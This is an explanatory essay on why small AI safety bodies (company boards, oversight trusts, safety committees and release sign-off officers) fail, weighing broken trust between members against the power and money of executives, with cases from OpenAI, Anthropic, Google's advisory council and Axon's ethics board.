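# How Broken Trust Between People Disables AI Safety Boards, Committees and Sign-offs

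## What small safety bodies do and how they can stop working

Several times a year, a company that builds advanced AI has to decide whether a new model is safe enough to release. In practice, a handful of people make that decision: the staff who tested the model, an executive or two, and a few directors who can object. Small groups also oversee other dangerous work. A nuclear regulator has a few commissioners at the top, and a drug trial usually has a small committee that can recommend stopping it.

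A small safety body is a group of roughly three to fifteen people with a formal role in judging or stopping a dangerous activity. If two members stop speaking to each other, they disrupt a committee of four far more than they would a department of four hundred. The best-known example in AI is the board of OpenAI, which dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, only for him to return four days later. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an outside review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust.

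### Four kinds of body

The most familiar small safety body is the company board. Directors set a company's priorities, oversee its risks and can replace its senior executives. But many work part-time and rely on management for information (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023, *How to design an AI ethics board*). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a board of seven seats. According to the pseudonymous writer loops (2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*), in October 2026 two founders and a director elected by investors held three of the seats, and an outside trust was responsible for filling the other four, one of which was vacant. An independent director is a board member who is not an executive, and some definitions also exclude anyone with a financial interest in the company.

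That outside trust is another kind of body, a trust or foundation that sits above the board and chooses directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats, meant for people with no financial stake in the company, and can elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). OpenAI has a non-profit foundation that can appoint and remove every director of its commercial company. Trustees do not run anything day to day. Their main power is over who sits on the board, and they used it, for instance, to appoint the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, as Anthropic announced. Much therefore depends on who the trustees are. Kevin Frazier, a specialist in AI law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the choice of five such people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

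A board may also delegate safety to a committee of a few directors who follow the subject more closely than the full board has time to. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, had four members when Fortune (2025) described it and was chaired by Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter.

The internal group or officer responsible for sign-off is closest to the work. Sign-off is the recorded approval that a named person or group must give before the company trains a model further or releases it. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer shares that job with the chief executive. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. Even an officer who signs alone depends on the people who wrote the assessment, so a small group is involved either way.

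Real companies are messier than this. Many directors of OpenAI's foundation also sit on the board of the commercial company that the foundation controls. One of Anthropic's trustees, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left the trust in August 2026 to become an executive of the company, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Outsiders also often cannot tell who makes the final decision or holds a veto, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* when they graded the published safety policies of twelve AI companies. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. These grades cover only the published policies, and a company may do more or less than its policy says.

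### One release, step by step

Suppose a company has all four bodies and wants to release a model in three weeks. The main worry is that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The numbers below mark each point where somebody has to take somebody else's word.

A team of six testers gets the model from the engineers and takes their word (1) that it is the version customers will use, not an earlier one with different safeguards. They test it for ten days and find that it gives some help, though less than they feared. Their manager was not there for most of that time, so she relies on them (2) when they report that they pushed hard and did not give up at the first refusal. She may not be able to tell from their chart of the results, because a lazy test can make an unsafe model look safe.

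The manager then cuts two hundred pages of results to eight for the officer who has to sign. He could ask for all two hundred, but with two other models in the queue he probably reads the eight and relies on her (3) to have kept in whatever would have changed his mind. He approves the release on one condition, that the engineers finish a filter for questions about pathogens. The chief executive promises that the filter will be working on launch day (4), so the officer's approval is now about as reliable as that promise.

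Next, the safety committee meets for two hours. Company leaders brief its members (5), an arrangement that OpenAI set out for its own committee in 2024. The members can ask whatever they like, but they have to know what to ask. They therefore need candour from the chief executive, which means telling an overseer what it needs to know, unasked and without misleading omissions. A chief executive who answers every question truthfully but doesn't mention that two testers objected to the release has not been candid. It would help if the members had an information right, which is a formal entitlement to see documents and question staff without going through the chief executive or the chair. Even then, a tester would have to be willing to speak frankly about the boss.

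The committee's chair reports to the full board. Most directors have not seen the test results and rely on her account and the chief executive's (6). Some weeks later, the trustees hear about the release at a regular briefing. They are responsible for judging whether the directors they chose are doing their job well, but most of what they know about this comes from directors and executives (7).

Orders also depend on trust. If the committee had refused, its members would have needed the chief executive to pass on the refusal and the engineers to report truthfully that they had stopped the launch (8).

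Actual procedures vary in the order of their steps. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide on the company's periodic risk reports and any release plans that follow from them, and the board and the trust find out afterwards. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing that explicitly requires Anthropic's management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

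Relying on other people for these eight points is not scandalous, because a committee that repeated every test would need its own laboratory, and its members would then have to trust the people working there. Some of this reliance is easier to replace than the rest. The engineers could settle (1) with a digital fingerprint of the model file, but there is no comparable check for whether a tester tried hard.

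### Trust in a person's skill and trust in their word

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. Trust therefore involves having something to lose, and it requires more than cooperation or predictability. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he doesn't trust if he knows a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming him. If a boss punishes everyone who brings bad news, employees can predict her behavior but won't risk bringing her bad news.

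People in a safety body are vulnerable mostly because they believe what others report. The psychologist Julian Rotter, in a 1967 definition that Mayer and colleagues quote, described interpersonal trust as the expectation that one can rely on another's word, promise or statement. If we combine vulnerability with this expectation, interpersonal trust means a willingness to rely on another person's word and conduct without checking, at some risk to oneself.

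Mayer and colleagues reduce the many qualities that make a person seem trustworthy to three: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so one can trust a person to run a biology test but not to negotiate a contract. Benevolence is the wish to do good to the trusting person, aside from any profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. The three can vary separately, and a perceived lack of any one can be enough to undermine trust.

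This separation is useful because people say they have "lost trust" in someone both when they doubt his skill and when they doubt his honesty. If a director thinks the head of testing is out of his depth, she can still read his report as an honest account of what he did. She can give it less weight or ask another team to repeat the work, and he will probably help them. Things are much worse if she thinks he is slanting the results. She does not know which parts of the report to discount, and she has no more reason to believe him when he says he has fixed the problem. She needs evidence from somebody he does not control. Her doubt is also likely to spread to everything else he has told her, whereas doubt about skill can stay within one subject.

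When a summary leaves out a bad result, a director often cannot tell whether the head of testing misunderstood it or hid it. She relies on what she already thinks of him, and an outside director who joined six months ago may know little about him. Mayer and colleagues propose that early in a relationship people rely mostly on signs of integrity, which they can get from third parties, and that judgments of benevolence matter more as they get to know each other. They offered this as a proposition for others to test, but it fits the position of someone who meets the executives a few times a year.

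Benevolence matters more to safety staff's trust in their managers than to managers' trust in them. Mayer and colleagues say that whether an employee would tell a manager about his own mistakes depends partly on whether he expects the manager to protect him or use the information against him. A tester who has found an error in last month's approved assessment faces the same choice. If she does not trust the people above her, they may never learn about the error, however much they trust her.

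### Conflict and factions

Distrust is different from disagreement, which comes in two kinds. Task conflict is disagreement about the content of the work, such as whether a model is safe to release. Relationship conflict is friction between people over personality, loyalty or conduct. A safety committee should have plenty of task conflict, since there is little reason to have several members if they never disagree about a release.

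People can mistake criticism of a decision for a personal attack. Suppose one director says that ten days of testing was too short. The director who approved the ten days hears an accusation that she is covering for the chief executive. By the next meeting they are arguing about who spoke to whom beforehand, and nobody has returned to the worthwhile question of whether ten days was enough.

A faction is a subgroup whose members coordinate with each other and withhold information from the rest. Three directors who compare notes about the chief executive in private and do not tell the other three are a faction, even if they are right about the chief executive and had good reason to act as they did. Four directors who always vote the same way but explain why to the whole board are a majority rather than a faction, because they withhold nothing.

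### Three ways a body is disabled

A safety body is disabled when it cannot decide, decides without the facts it needs, or makes decisions that people do not obey. A quarrel alone is not a failure, because directors can dislike each other for years and still read the evidence, vote, and see the company carry out the vote.

In an invented example, a committee of four cannot decide on a release because it is evenly split and neither side will attend a meeting the other has called. Companies have rules to prevent such deadlocks, but the rules have side effects. Before Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its certificate of incorporation let the chief executive break a tied board vote, according to loops. Such a rule ends a deadlock, but it also gives the deciding vote to the person the board is supposed to oversee.

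A safety body can fail because it lacks the facts. For example, a board might approve a model unanimously because the head of testing left the worst result out of the summary. This failure is the hardest to notice, since the meeting goes well and the minutes look fine. It can happen without anyone lying, such as when a tester is frightened, a summary is rushed, or a faction keeps what it knows to itself.

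A safety body can also stop working because people don't obey it. For example, a safety committee orders a halt, but the engineers release the model anyway because the chief executive told them to. Forced reversals count too. If directors withdraw an order two days later because the staff have threatened to leave, someone else has made the decision, even though the directors formally changed it.

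An advisory board does not fit this last form well, because it can only recommend and nobody is obliged to obey it. Axon, which makes Taser weapons, had an AI ethics board of eleven members. Schuett and colleagues recount that nine of them resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them first. Axon had not defied an order, but the members could still stop advising it.

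These forms of failure can occur together. For example, a faction may withhold its evidence, the other members vote without seeing it, and the losing side then refuses to carry out the decision. But a body that has the facts and reaches a decision that is followed is not disabled, even if the decision was bad or stopped a release that the executives wanted.

When the members of such a body fall out and it then fails in one of these ways, people disagree about the role of the broken trust. Some blame it for the failure, while others think that whoever held the power and the money would have won however well the members got along. Still others doubt that the loss of trust was harmful at all, since an overseer who stops believing what she hears may be doing her job.

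## The view that broken trust is what disables these bodies

A safety committee's formal powers, such as the power to halt a release, usually change slowly. If the committee becomes useless within days, something else must have changed, and the relationships between its members are an obvious place to look. On this view, those relationships fail first, and the committee's votes and paperwork are affected later. The outside review of Sam Altman's dismissal blamed a breakdown in trust at OpenAI, and a feud among heart surgeons at St George's Hospital in London could be explained the same way.

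On this view, when people stop believing one another, they interpret disagreement differently and share less of what they know. A body that works almost entirely through conversations and summaries cannot function with much of this. Researchers have studied most of the steps in this argument, though usually in ordinary work teams.

### From a disagreement to a departure

Suppose Ruth chairs a six-member safety committee, and one of the members, Daniel, used to run a testing laboratory. Daniel says the company used tasks that were too easy when it tested whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. Ruth, who chose the tasks, could take this as a comment on the tasks or on her.

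Her choice probably depends on whether she trusts him. *Task conflict and relationship conflict in top management teams* (Simons and Peterson, 2000) studied 70 teams to find out why arguments about the work and personal friction so often go together. People may mistake criticism of their work for a personal attack, they may argue so harshly that they become hostile, or they may already be hostile and therefore find fault with each other's proposals. The two kinds of conflict went together less in teams with more trust. Simons and Peterson took this as support for the first explanation, since trust affects how a person interprets a remark. Harsh tactics seemed to play only a weak part.

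The mistake is easy to make because people quickly come to identify with whatever position they take in an argument, according to *When Task Conflict Becomes Personal* (Günter, van Emmerik and colleagues, 2016). Ruth therefore defends her tasks as she would defend herself, and Daniel, who thought he was talking about cyberattacks, responds in kind. Günter and colleagues measured conflict three times in 60 teams at a health care organization. Arguments about the work predicted growing personal friction only in teams whose members thought the team was performing poorly. A group that believes it is doing well can apparently argue without falling out. This is a concern for a safety committee because its successes are mostly accidents that did not happen, so its members may go for years without a clear sign that they are doing a good job.

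Once Daniel expects Ruth to treat his doubts as attacks, he will probably keep the smaller ones to himself. Conflict and low trust tend to occur together. De Wit, Greer and Jehn (2012), in *The paradox of intragroup conflict*, pooled 116 studies of 8,880 groups, and the full results appear in de Wit's doctoral thesis of the same title (2013). The correlation between trust and relationship conflict was −0.53, where −1 would mean that one always falls as the other rises and 0 would mean no connection. Even task conflict had a correlation of −0.45 with trust. Rispens, Greer and Jehn (2007), in *It could be worse*, examined trust as the link between conflict and how well a group seems to perform.

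These studies measured trust, though, not whether people held back information. Some evidence suggests that hostility also makes people worse at using the information they have. *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction* (De Dreu and Weingart, 2003) describes an experiment by Carnevale and Probst in which people who expected a cooperative negotiation became more flexible and creative thinkers, while those who expected a hostile one became much less so. On the committee, Daniel may therefore say less, and Ruth may also think less clearly about what he does say.

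Before the next meeting, Daniel phones two members to find out whether anyone agrees with him, as a careful member of a healthy committee might. But Ruth hears about the calls and phones the other two. By the time the six meet, each side has agreed on what to say and what to leave out, so the committee has two factions. The step from private calls to factions rests more on reasoning than on research, and directors often talk before meetings without doing harm.

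The committee is likely to split along a line that already exists. Lau and Murnighan (1998), in *Demographic diversity and faultlines*, introduced the idea of a faultline, a line along which a group tends to divide because of how its members' characteristics align. If Daniel and his two allies are all scientists who joined last year from outside the company, while Ruth and hers are all early employees with business backgrounds, then profession and tenure divide the committee into the same two groups. If one of the scientists were also an early employee, she would have something in common with both sides and the split would be less natural.

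Some boards have a dividing line between factions from the beginning. Veltrop, Hermes and colleagues (2015), in *A Tale of Two Factions*, point out that board members often join as delegates of particular interest groups. They studied Dutch pension funds, and an earlier version of the work, Haan, Postma and colleagues (2012), *A Tale of Two Factions*, reports data on 313 boards. Members handled conflict more competitively when the factions differed more in their demographics, and the statistical link ran through members' sense that the board had split into subgroups. The effect was weaker on boards whose members did more to review how they worked together. *Factional groups* makes a similar argument about joint ventures, where managers represent two parent companies. It argues that faultlines lead to conflict, which leads to poor performance. Anthropic's board also has potential factions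 built into it, because it combines founders with directors chosen by outsiders.

*Why do faultlines matter?* (2007) presents a computer model in which team members influence one another, are drawn to people like themselves and reject people who are different. Faultlines could damage the simulated teams even when members' demographic traits were unrelated to their opinions at the start. Ruth and Daniel's committee could likewise end up with a "scientists' view" and a "business view" of the release, although nobody's profession had predicted their opinion a month earlier.

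There is also evidence from corporate boards. *Gender and racial minorities on corporate boards* used 14 years of data on 262 large American companies and linked faultlines to worse company performance. The link was somewhat weaker where directors had served together for longer. Mendiratta, one of the researchers, says in ResponseSource's *Diverse boards with misaligned skills hurt business performance* that subgroups lead to poorer communication and decisions. That is close to the claim that members share less, but a company's financial performance is a very indirect measure of whether its directors heard about a bad test result.

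Finally, someone leaves or the others remove him. De Wit reports that relationship conflict correlated at −0.47 with members' commitment to the group and −0.54 with their satisfaction. These figures measure feelings, not resignations, but a member who no longer cares about the group is presumably more likely to leave. If Daniel goes, the committee loses one of its six votes and perhaps the only person who could tell whether a test was too easy. The remaining five may get along much better afterwards, even though the committee may have become worse at judging tests.

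The steps can also reinforce each other. Randall Peterson, who co-wrote the study of 70 management teams, later looked at groups that mix people inclined to trust with people who are not. In London Business School's *Trust us*, he describes a strong downward spiral of distrust, conflict and poor performance, and draws the admittedly impractical conclusion that organizations need teams made up entirely of trusting people or entirely of distrustful ones. A safety committee is likely to be mixed, since companies want both insiders who know the business and outsiders who doubt it.

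### What the pooled studies found

The main evidence that conflict harms a group's work comes from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies into one estimate. In a typical study, team members answer survey questions such as "How much friction is present in your work group", and researchers compare the answers with a measure of team performance.

In 2003, De Dreu and Weingart found that task conflict and relationship conflict had about the same negative correlation with performance, although management textbooks generally taught that task conflict was useful and only relationship conflict was harmful. Nine years later, de Wit and colleagues analyzed far more studies and no longer found a negative correlation for task conflict. The most recent update, *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited* by Yuan, Yin and Sun, covers 268 independent samples of teams and reports a slightly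 negative correlation for task conflict. It also includes process conflict (disagreement about who does what and how) and status conflict (a struggle over rank within the group).

The table gives each estimated correlation with team performance, corrected for measurement error, with the number of studies or samples in brackets.

| Type of conflict | De Dreu and Weingart | de Wit | Yuan and colleagues |
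|---|---|---|---|
| Task | −0.23 (25) | −0.01 (95) | −0.09 (211) |
| Relationship | −0.22 (24) | −0.16 (80) | −0.28 (204) |
| Process | — | −0.15 (24) | −0.33 (40) |
| Status | — | — | −0.38 (15) |

A correlation of −0.28 is a modest handicap. If both scores follow a bell curve, a team with above-average relationship conflict has about a 41% chance of performing better than average, compared with 59% for a team with below-average conflict. For task conflict, at −0.09, the chances are 47% and 53%, a difference that would be hard to notice without a large study.

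The correlations also vary widely around the averages. Yuan and colleagues estimate that the true correlation for task conflict lies between −0.48 and 0.30 in the middle 80% of situations, so arguing about the work seems to do serious damage in some teams and to help in others.

The most useful clue for the broken-trust view is that task conflict is more strongly linked to poor performance in teams where it accompanies relationship conflict. De Dreu and Weingart grouped their studies by how closely the two kinds of conflict went together. The correlation between task conflict and performance was −0.10 where the overlap was weak and −0.35 where it was strong. Both later meta-analyses found the same pattern in larger sets of studies. We should expect this if the damage comes from people taking disagreements personally. Daniel's criticism of the cyberattack tasks does the committee little harm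 as long as people treat it as a criticism of the tasks.

It would be unwise to assume that directors are immune to the harm task conflict can do. In the studies that de Wit pooled, task conflict had a slightly positive correlation with performance in top management teams (0.09) and a negative one in teams lower down (−0.21), perhaps because senior people are better at arguing. But the uncertainty range around 0.09 included zero, and Yuan and colleagues, who had more samples, found no reliable difference between top teams and others.

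The evidence on trust itself is more consistent. De Jong, Dirks and Gillespie (2016), in *Trust and team performance*, combined 112 studies of 7,763 teams and found a correlation of 0.30 between trust within a team and its performance. On the same bell-curve assumption, a team with above-average trust has about a 60% chance of above-average performance. The relationship held after they accounted for members' trust in their leader and the team's past performance. It also held whether trust rested on a judgment of someone's reliability or on an emotional bond.

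According to the summary in Agility Visual's *What is trust in teams?*, the link was stronger when members relied more on each other's work and when they differed more in authority and skills. ScienceForWork's *Trust* describes high differences in authority as leaders making decisions and relying on others to carry them out. A safety body usually meets all these conditions. The officer who signs relies on testers to run the biology tests, the testers rely on him to sign, and neither can stop a launch without the engineers. If trust matters more in such teams, the average of 0.30 may understate its importance for a safety body.

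Morrissette (2020), in *Trust and performance in business teams*, objects that de Jong and colleagues treated teams, firms, school districts and schools as equivalent, which makes it harder to know what their average describes. The paper therefore pooled only business teams, 3,671 of them from 55 studies, and still found a large positive relationship between trust and performance. The objection is fair, but it doesn't seem to show that trust is unimportant.

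### Fifteen pairs

Six people have fewer chances to fall out than sixty, but a small committee can still have many relationships that might break down, because every member deals directly with every other member. Six members form 6 × 5 ÷ 2 = 15 pairs, and the number of pairs grows faster than the number of members.

If each pair has a 2% chance of a serious rupture each year, and the pairs are independent, the chance that all 15 relationships survive the year is 0.98^15, or about 74%. A serious rupture here means that the two people stop believing each other or stop speaking. The chance of at least one rupture is therefore about 26% in a year and about 70% over four years, even though any particular pair would probably avoid one. A committee of three has only three pairs and a yearly chance of about 6%, while a body of fifteen has 105 pairs and a yearly chance of about 88%.

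The 2% is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. At 1%, the yearly chance of at least one rupture among six members falls to 14%, and at 5% it rises to 54%. The meta-analyses can't supply the right figure because they compare whole teams, and Yuan and colleagues warn against applying their results to pairs. Ruptures also aren't independent, since one dishonest member can ruin five relationships at once and a quarrel between two people can draw in their friends. If the average rate stays at 2% but ruptures cluster, fewer committees will have any in a given year, but those that do will often have several.

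A lasting rupture between Ruth and Daniel need not disable the committee, but it can block a decision that needs both their votes. Suppose a halt requires four votes, and exactly four members favor one, including Ruth and Daniel. If Daniel proposes the halt and Ruth will not support anything he proposes, it fails, although most of the committee wanted it. A rupture can also cut off information. If the testers bring their worries to Daniel, and Ruth keeps his items off the agenda, the other four vote without knowing what the testers know. The rupture would matter much less if all six members received the test results directly.

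If only three of the 15 pairs matter in one of these ways, the yearly chance of a disabling rupture is about 6%, not 26%. If instead the chair is the only source of information for everyone else, the five pairs that include her matter, and the chance is about 10%. Nobody can be sure in advance which pairs will matter, since a relationship that was irrelevant in May can decide a close vote in June. Some of the most important pairs also include someone outside the committee, as with the chair and the chief executive, so counting only pairs of members can underestimate the risk.

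This arithmetic makes the broken-trust view more plausible, because serious quarrels should be fairly common in small safety bodies even if everyone is reasonable. But it also limits the view, because most of these quarrels should do no lasting harm to a body's work. A quarrel that someone discovers after a failure may have been one of the harmless ones.

### Does the quarrel come first?

Few of the teams in these studies resembled a safety board. Of the 211 samples that Yuan and colleagues used for task conflict, 44 were student teams whose performance was measured by a grade. Only eight samples measured decision quality, which matters most in a safety committee. In those eight, the correlation between task conflict and decision quality was 0.19, with a range of uncertainty from −0.29 to 0.67. For relationship conflict, the correlation with decision quality was −0.04 across seven samples,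 also with a very wide range of uncertainty. So although there is strong evidence that personal friction goes with worse teamwork in general, there is almost none either way on whether it leads to worse decisions.

Studies of ordinary teams also provide little evidence about extreme cases. A questionnaire about friction in a sales team will mostly measure irritation, while the broken-trust view is about people who no longer believe each other at all. The damage may grow sharply once trust is gone. Teams that have already fallen apart seldom fill in questionnaires, so the studies could understate the harm.

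Another weakness of the questionnaires is that members often report both the conflict and the performance. Someone who is fed up with his colleagues will probably report more conflict and worse performance. In Yuan and colleagues' data, the correlation between relationship conflict and performance was about −0.41 when members rated their own team's performance and −0.24 when the measure came from elsewhere. Some of the apparent harm therefore probably reflects the raters' bad mood, but a good part of it remains.

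*Why won't task conflict cooperate?* argues that the types of conflict overlap so much that it is difficult to isolate the effect of each. The wording of the questions also matters. Yuan and colleagues found an average of −0.12 for task conflict with the most common questionnaire, which asks in general terms about conflicts and disagreements, and about 0.17 with one that asks about debates and discussions. The gap shrank once they allowed for other differences between the studies. Still, people who say that their team has a lot of "conflict" may mean that the arguments have already turned sour.

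The most serious difficulty is that nearly all this evidence is correlational, and poor performance can itself produce conflict. Failure is stressful, so people start to question the plan and then to blame each other. De Dreu and Weingart raised this possibility about their own results, and thought that conflict and poor performance were probably each causing the other. The health care study also suggests that poor performance can lead to conflict, since arguments became personal only in teams that already thought they were doing badly.

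The timing of the measurements makes it less likely that relationship conflict is just a reaction to bad results. In the studies that measured performance later than conflict, the estimate from Yuan and colleagues was −0.03 for task conflict but −0.26 for relationship conflict. The correlation for relationship conflict also seemed to grow stronger as more time passed, though they call that test preliminary. A shared cause is still possible, such as an incompetent leader who first angers people and later ruins the project. De Jong and colleagues found that trust still mattered after accounting for past performance, which makes it less likely that low trust is just a reaction to bad results but again doesn't rule out a shared cause.

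For ordinary teams, then, it is reasonable to believe that broken trust does some harm of its own. Whether it explains a particular safety body's failure depends on which came first. Suppose that Ruth's committee ordered two halts last year and the chief executive ignored both. Daniel now thinks Ruth should have resigned in protest, Ruth thinks Daniel is grandstanding, and they no longer speak. An investigator who arrives now will find distrust, and the members will probably say it ruined the committee. But the committee stopped working when the chief executive ignored the first halt, and its members still got along then.

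## The view that power and money decide the outcome

People who think that power and money decide the outcome would call Ruth's committee a typical case. They think a safety body fails when the people it should restrain control its money, staff and information, and that its members quarrel later, when they can do little except blame each other.

Suppose Ruth and Daniel are close friends and all six members trust each other completely. They want to delay a launch by three months, which would cost the company $400 million. The chief executive doesn't need to turn them against each other. He pays the testers, so he can move the two best ones to another project and leave the committee with less thorough reports. He can send the briefing papers the night before the meeting. If he has a say in who sits on the committee, he can wait for Daniel's term to end and push for someone less cautious. And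 if the committee orders the delay anyway, the engineers still work for him. The members can complain, but he will weigh their complaints against the $400 million a delay would cost.

Money can also keep information from reaching an overseer. The former OpenAI safety researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said he gave up his equity to avoid being bound by an exit agreement that would have stopped him from criticizing the company. According to Fortune (2024), Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. But even a clause that nobody enforces can keep people quiet, because someone with most of their savings in company shares will not want to be the first to test it.

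### The argument from profit pressure

Toner and McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Altman, later made this case in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* (2024). They recall joining the board hoping that OpenAI's unusual structure could be a model for others, but they came to believe that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and that governments should regulate instead. They think an ordinary company has even less chance of governing itself than OpenAI, which had a charitable mission and a non-profit in charge.

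One failure is weak evidence that power and money decide the outcome, since a different board might have handled the same structure better. Toner and McCauley, the best-known witnesses for this view, also lost their fight, and losing is easier to accept if nobody could have won. They don't blame money alone. *Former OpenAI board members accuse CEO Sam Altman* (The Decoder, 2024) reports their claim that many executives had told the board Altman was creating "a toxic culture of lying". Their account therefore also supports the view that broken trust was to blame, though Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined OpenAI's board after Altman's dismissal, rejected it.

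The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use "amoral drift" to mean companies' tendency to shed their social commitments under market pressure. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains their model, in which this can happen even if all the shareholders are decent people.

Imagine a shareholder who owns 1,000 shares worth $100 each in a company that keeps its local river clean. A bidder who plans to pollute the river offers $110 a share, so she would gain $10,000 by selling. She would give up $50,000 to save the river if the decision were hers alone. But thousands of other people own shares, and the chance that hers decide the takeover is perhaps one in 10,000. Protecting the river by keeping her shares is therefore worth only about $5 to her, far less than the $10,000 she would gain by selling. She sells, the others reason in the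 same way, and the bidder wins although most of them wanted a clean river. A board that expects this may start polluting first, to keep the share price up and deter the bidder.

This model did not fit OpenAI or Anthropic when the chapter came out. Both were private companies with boards designed to resist pressure from investors. The chapter argues that they guarded against the wrong people. AI companies need scarce researchers and enormous amounts of computing power, and they paid for both partly with a share of future profits. This turned employees and suppliers into what the chapter calls "superstakeholders", who want profit as much as any shareholder but can also cripple the company by leaving.

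OpenAI's employees had large sums at stake. In February 2024 the company let them sell shares at a price that valued it at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier, so a holding worth $1 million had grown to about $2.8 million. Microsoft supplied the computing power, and Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralyzed without Microsoft's servers. When the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft in November 2023, both the employees and Microsoft had leverage over the board, although the chapter's account of what everyone was thinking that week is openly speculative.

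Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita, who first applied the idea of amoral drift to AI companies, points out that a rival can get around almost any rule a company adopts by hiring its people. The law professor Matteo Gatti explains Tallarita's reasoning in a review for Jotwell. If Microsoft had hired Altman and his colleagues, it would in effect have bought OpenAI without paying the shareholders, and none of OpenAI's restrictions would have applied. Even a perfect contract against putting profit first would not solve the problem, because investors would prefer companies that had not signed one. Tallarita allows that a watertight design may be possible, but says "no corporate planner has come up with one" (quoted in Board Agenda, 2023).

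Money also affects who can hold an overseer to account. Anthropic's legal advisers have said that the company can sue the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, as can stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that stockholders might sue a trustee who cost them money but would be unlikely to sue one who had let a dangerous and profitable product through.

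If this is correct, changing what people earn money for would be more useful than helping directors get along. The chapter considers giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. But whoever measured safety would then have great influence over everyone's pay. Such grants also typically pay out after about three years, so they would do little to make a researcher worry about a disaster ten years away. Tallarita similarly thinks the best hope for private governance is to make safety profitable, though he doubts that any form of corporate governance can handle catastrophic risks.

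### Nine days at Google

Google's external AI council is a good test of the power view, because its members had almost no power and no time to quarrel. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) announced the council of eight outsiders on March 26, 2019. They included a philosopher, a privacy researcher and a former diplomat, and were due to meet four times that year. Kent Walker, who ran Google's global affairs, said the council could not veto projects but its reports would "help keep us honest", according to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an "AI council" to head off controversy* (2019).

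Critics immediately objected to two of the members. One ran a drone company, and the other, Kay Coles James, was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and had opposed LGBTQ rights. Within days, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti said he had declined his invitation, and Google employees started a petition against James, according to The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council amid complaints* (2019). Nearly 2,500 employees signed it. On April 4, Google added a note to the top of its original announcement, saying that the council could not function as the company wanted and that Google was ending it.

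The council never met. Joanna Bryson, one of its members, writes in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* (2019) that they would have spent a whole day at the first meeting looking for weaknesses in Google's draft policy on face recognition. She thought the people she had talked to at Google were deeply worried about the technology. So the council might have been useful even without a veto.

This case supports the part of the view about power, but not the part about money. Google could create the council with a blog post and end it with a note on the same post, whatever the members thought of each other. But profit seems to have had little to do with the decision, since the council had not yet cost Google any sales. Its opponents were employees, many of whom presumably owned Google shares, and they used their influence to object to a member's views. This is hard to reconcile with the theory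 of superstakeholders, because employees whose shares give them a reason to want profit can still use their power for other things.

Outside experts also disagreed about what had gone wrong. In *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, MIT Technology Review asked a dozen of them. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute wanted such boards to have real authority, and Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness said the council needed the power to refuse projects. The philosopher Patrick Lin thought Google should have appointed more trained ethicists, while Ellen Pao, who founded the diversity group Project Include, criticized the company for not telling the members who they would be working with. Giving the council a veto would not have satisfied the employees who signed the petition, because they would probably have been even more upset to see James with real power.

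### Axon's advisers and the Taser drone

Axon's AI ethics board was also purely advisory, but it lasted about three years and got results. Axon kept face recognition out of its products and withdrew a tool that collected data from social media, and the board's members believed they had influenced both decisions. They describe this record in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022).

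In the spring of 2022, Axon asked the board about a small trial of drones armed with Tasers, which police would have used only where they might otherwise have fired a gun. The members voted 8–4 against the trial, but they knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also set out the controls the trial would need. They were starting to write a public report when, on June 2, shortly after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it wanted to place Taser drones in schools and other public places, along with cameras streaming live video.

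The board members had pleaded with Axon to hold back, and the company had promised to consult them. Four days after the announcement, nine of them resigned, writing that they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner". Schuett and colleagues say the board had eleven members, but twelve people voted, and Fortune (2022) also reports twelve.

Only eight board members had voted against the trial, so if all nine who resigned had voted, at least one had voted for it, and people who had disagreed about the drones a few weeks earlier left together. The board seems to have had plenty of task conflict but little sign of factions. If bad relations between members were the usual cause of failure, this board should have been fairly safe.

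But the members achieved more by resigning than by voting. Axon halted the drone project, as MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reports, although its chief executive, Rick Smith, had said the week before that he was pressing ahead. Resigning gave the members no additional formal power, but they had public reputations, and Axon sells to police departments that answer to the public. The resignations probably worked because they made the project more embarrassing, although Axon was also facing criticism from elsewhere.

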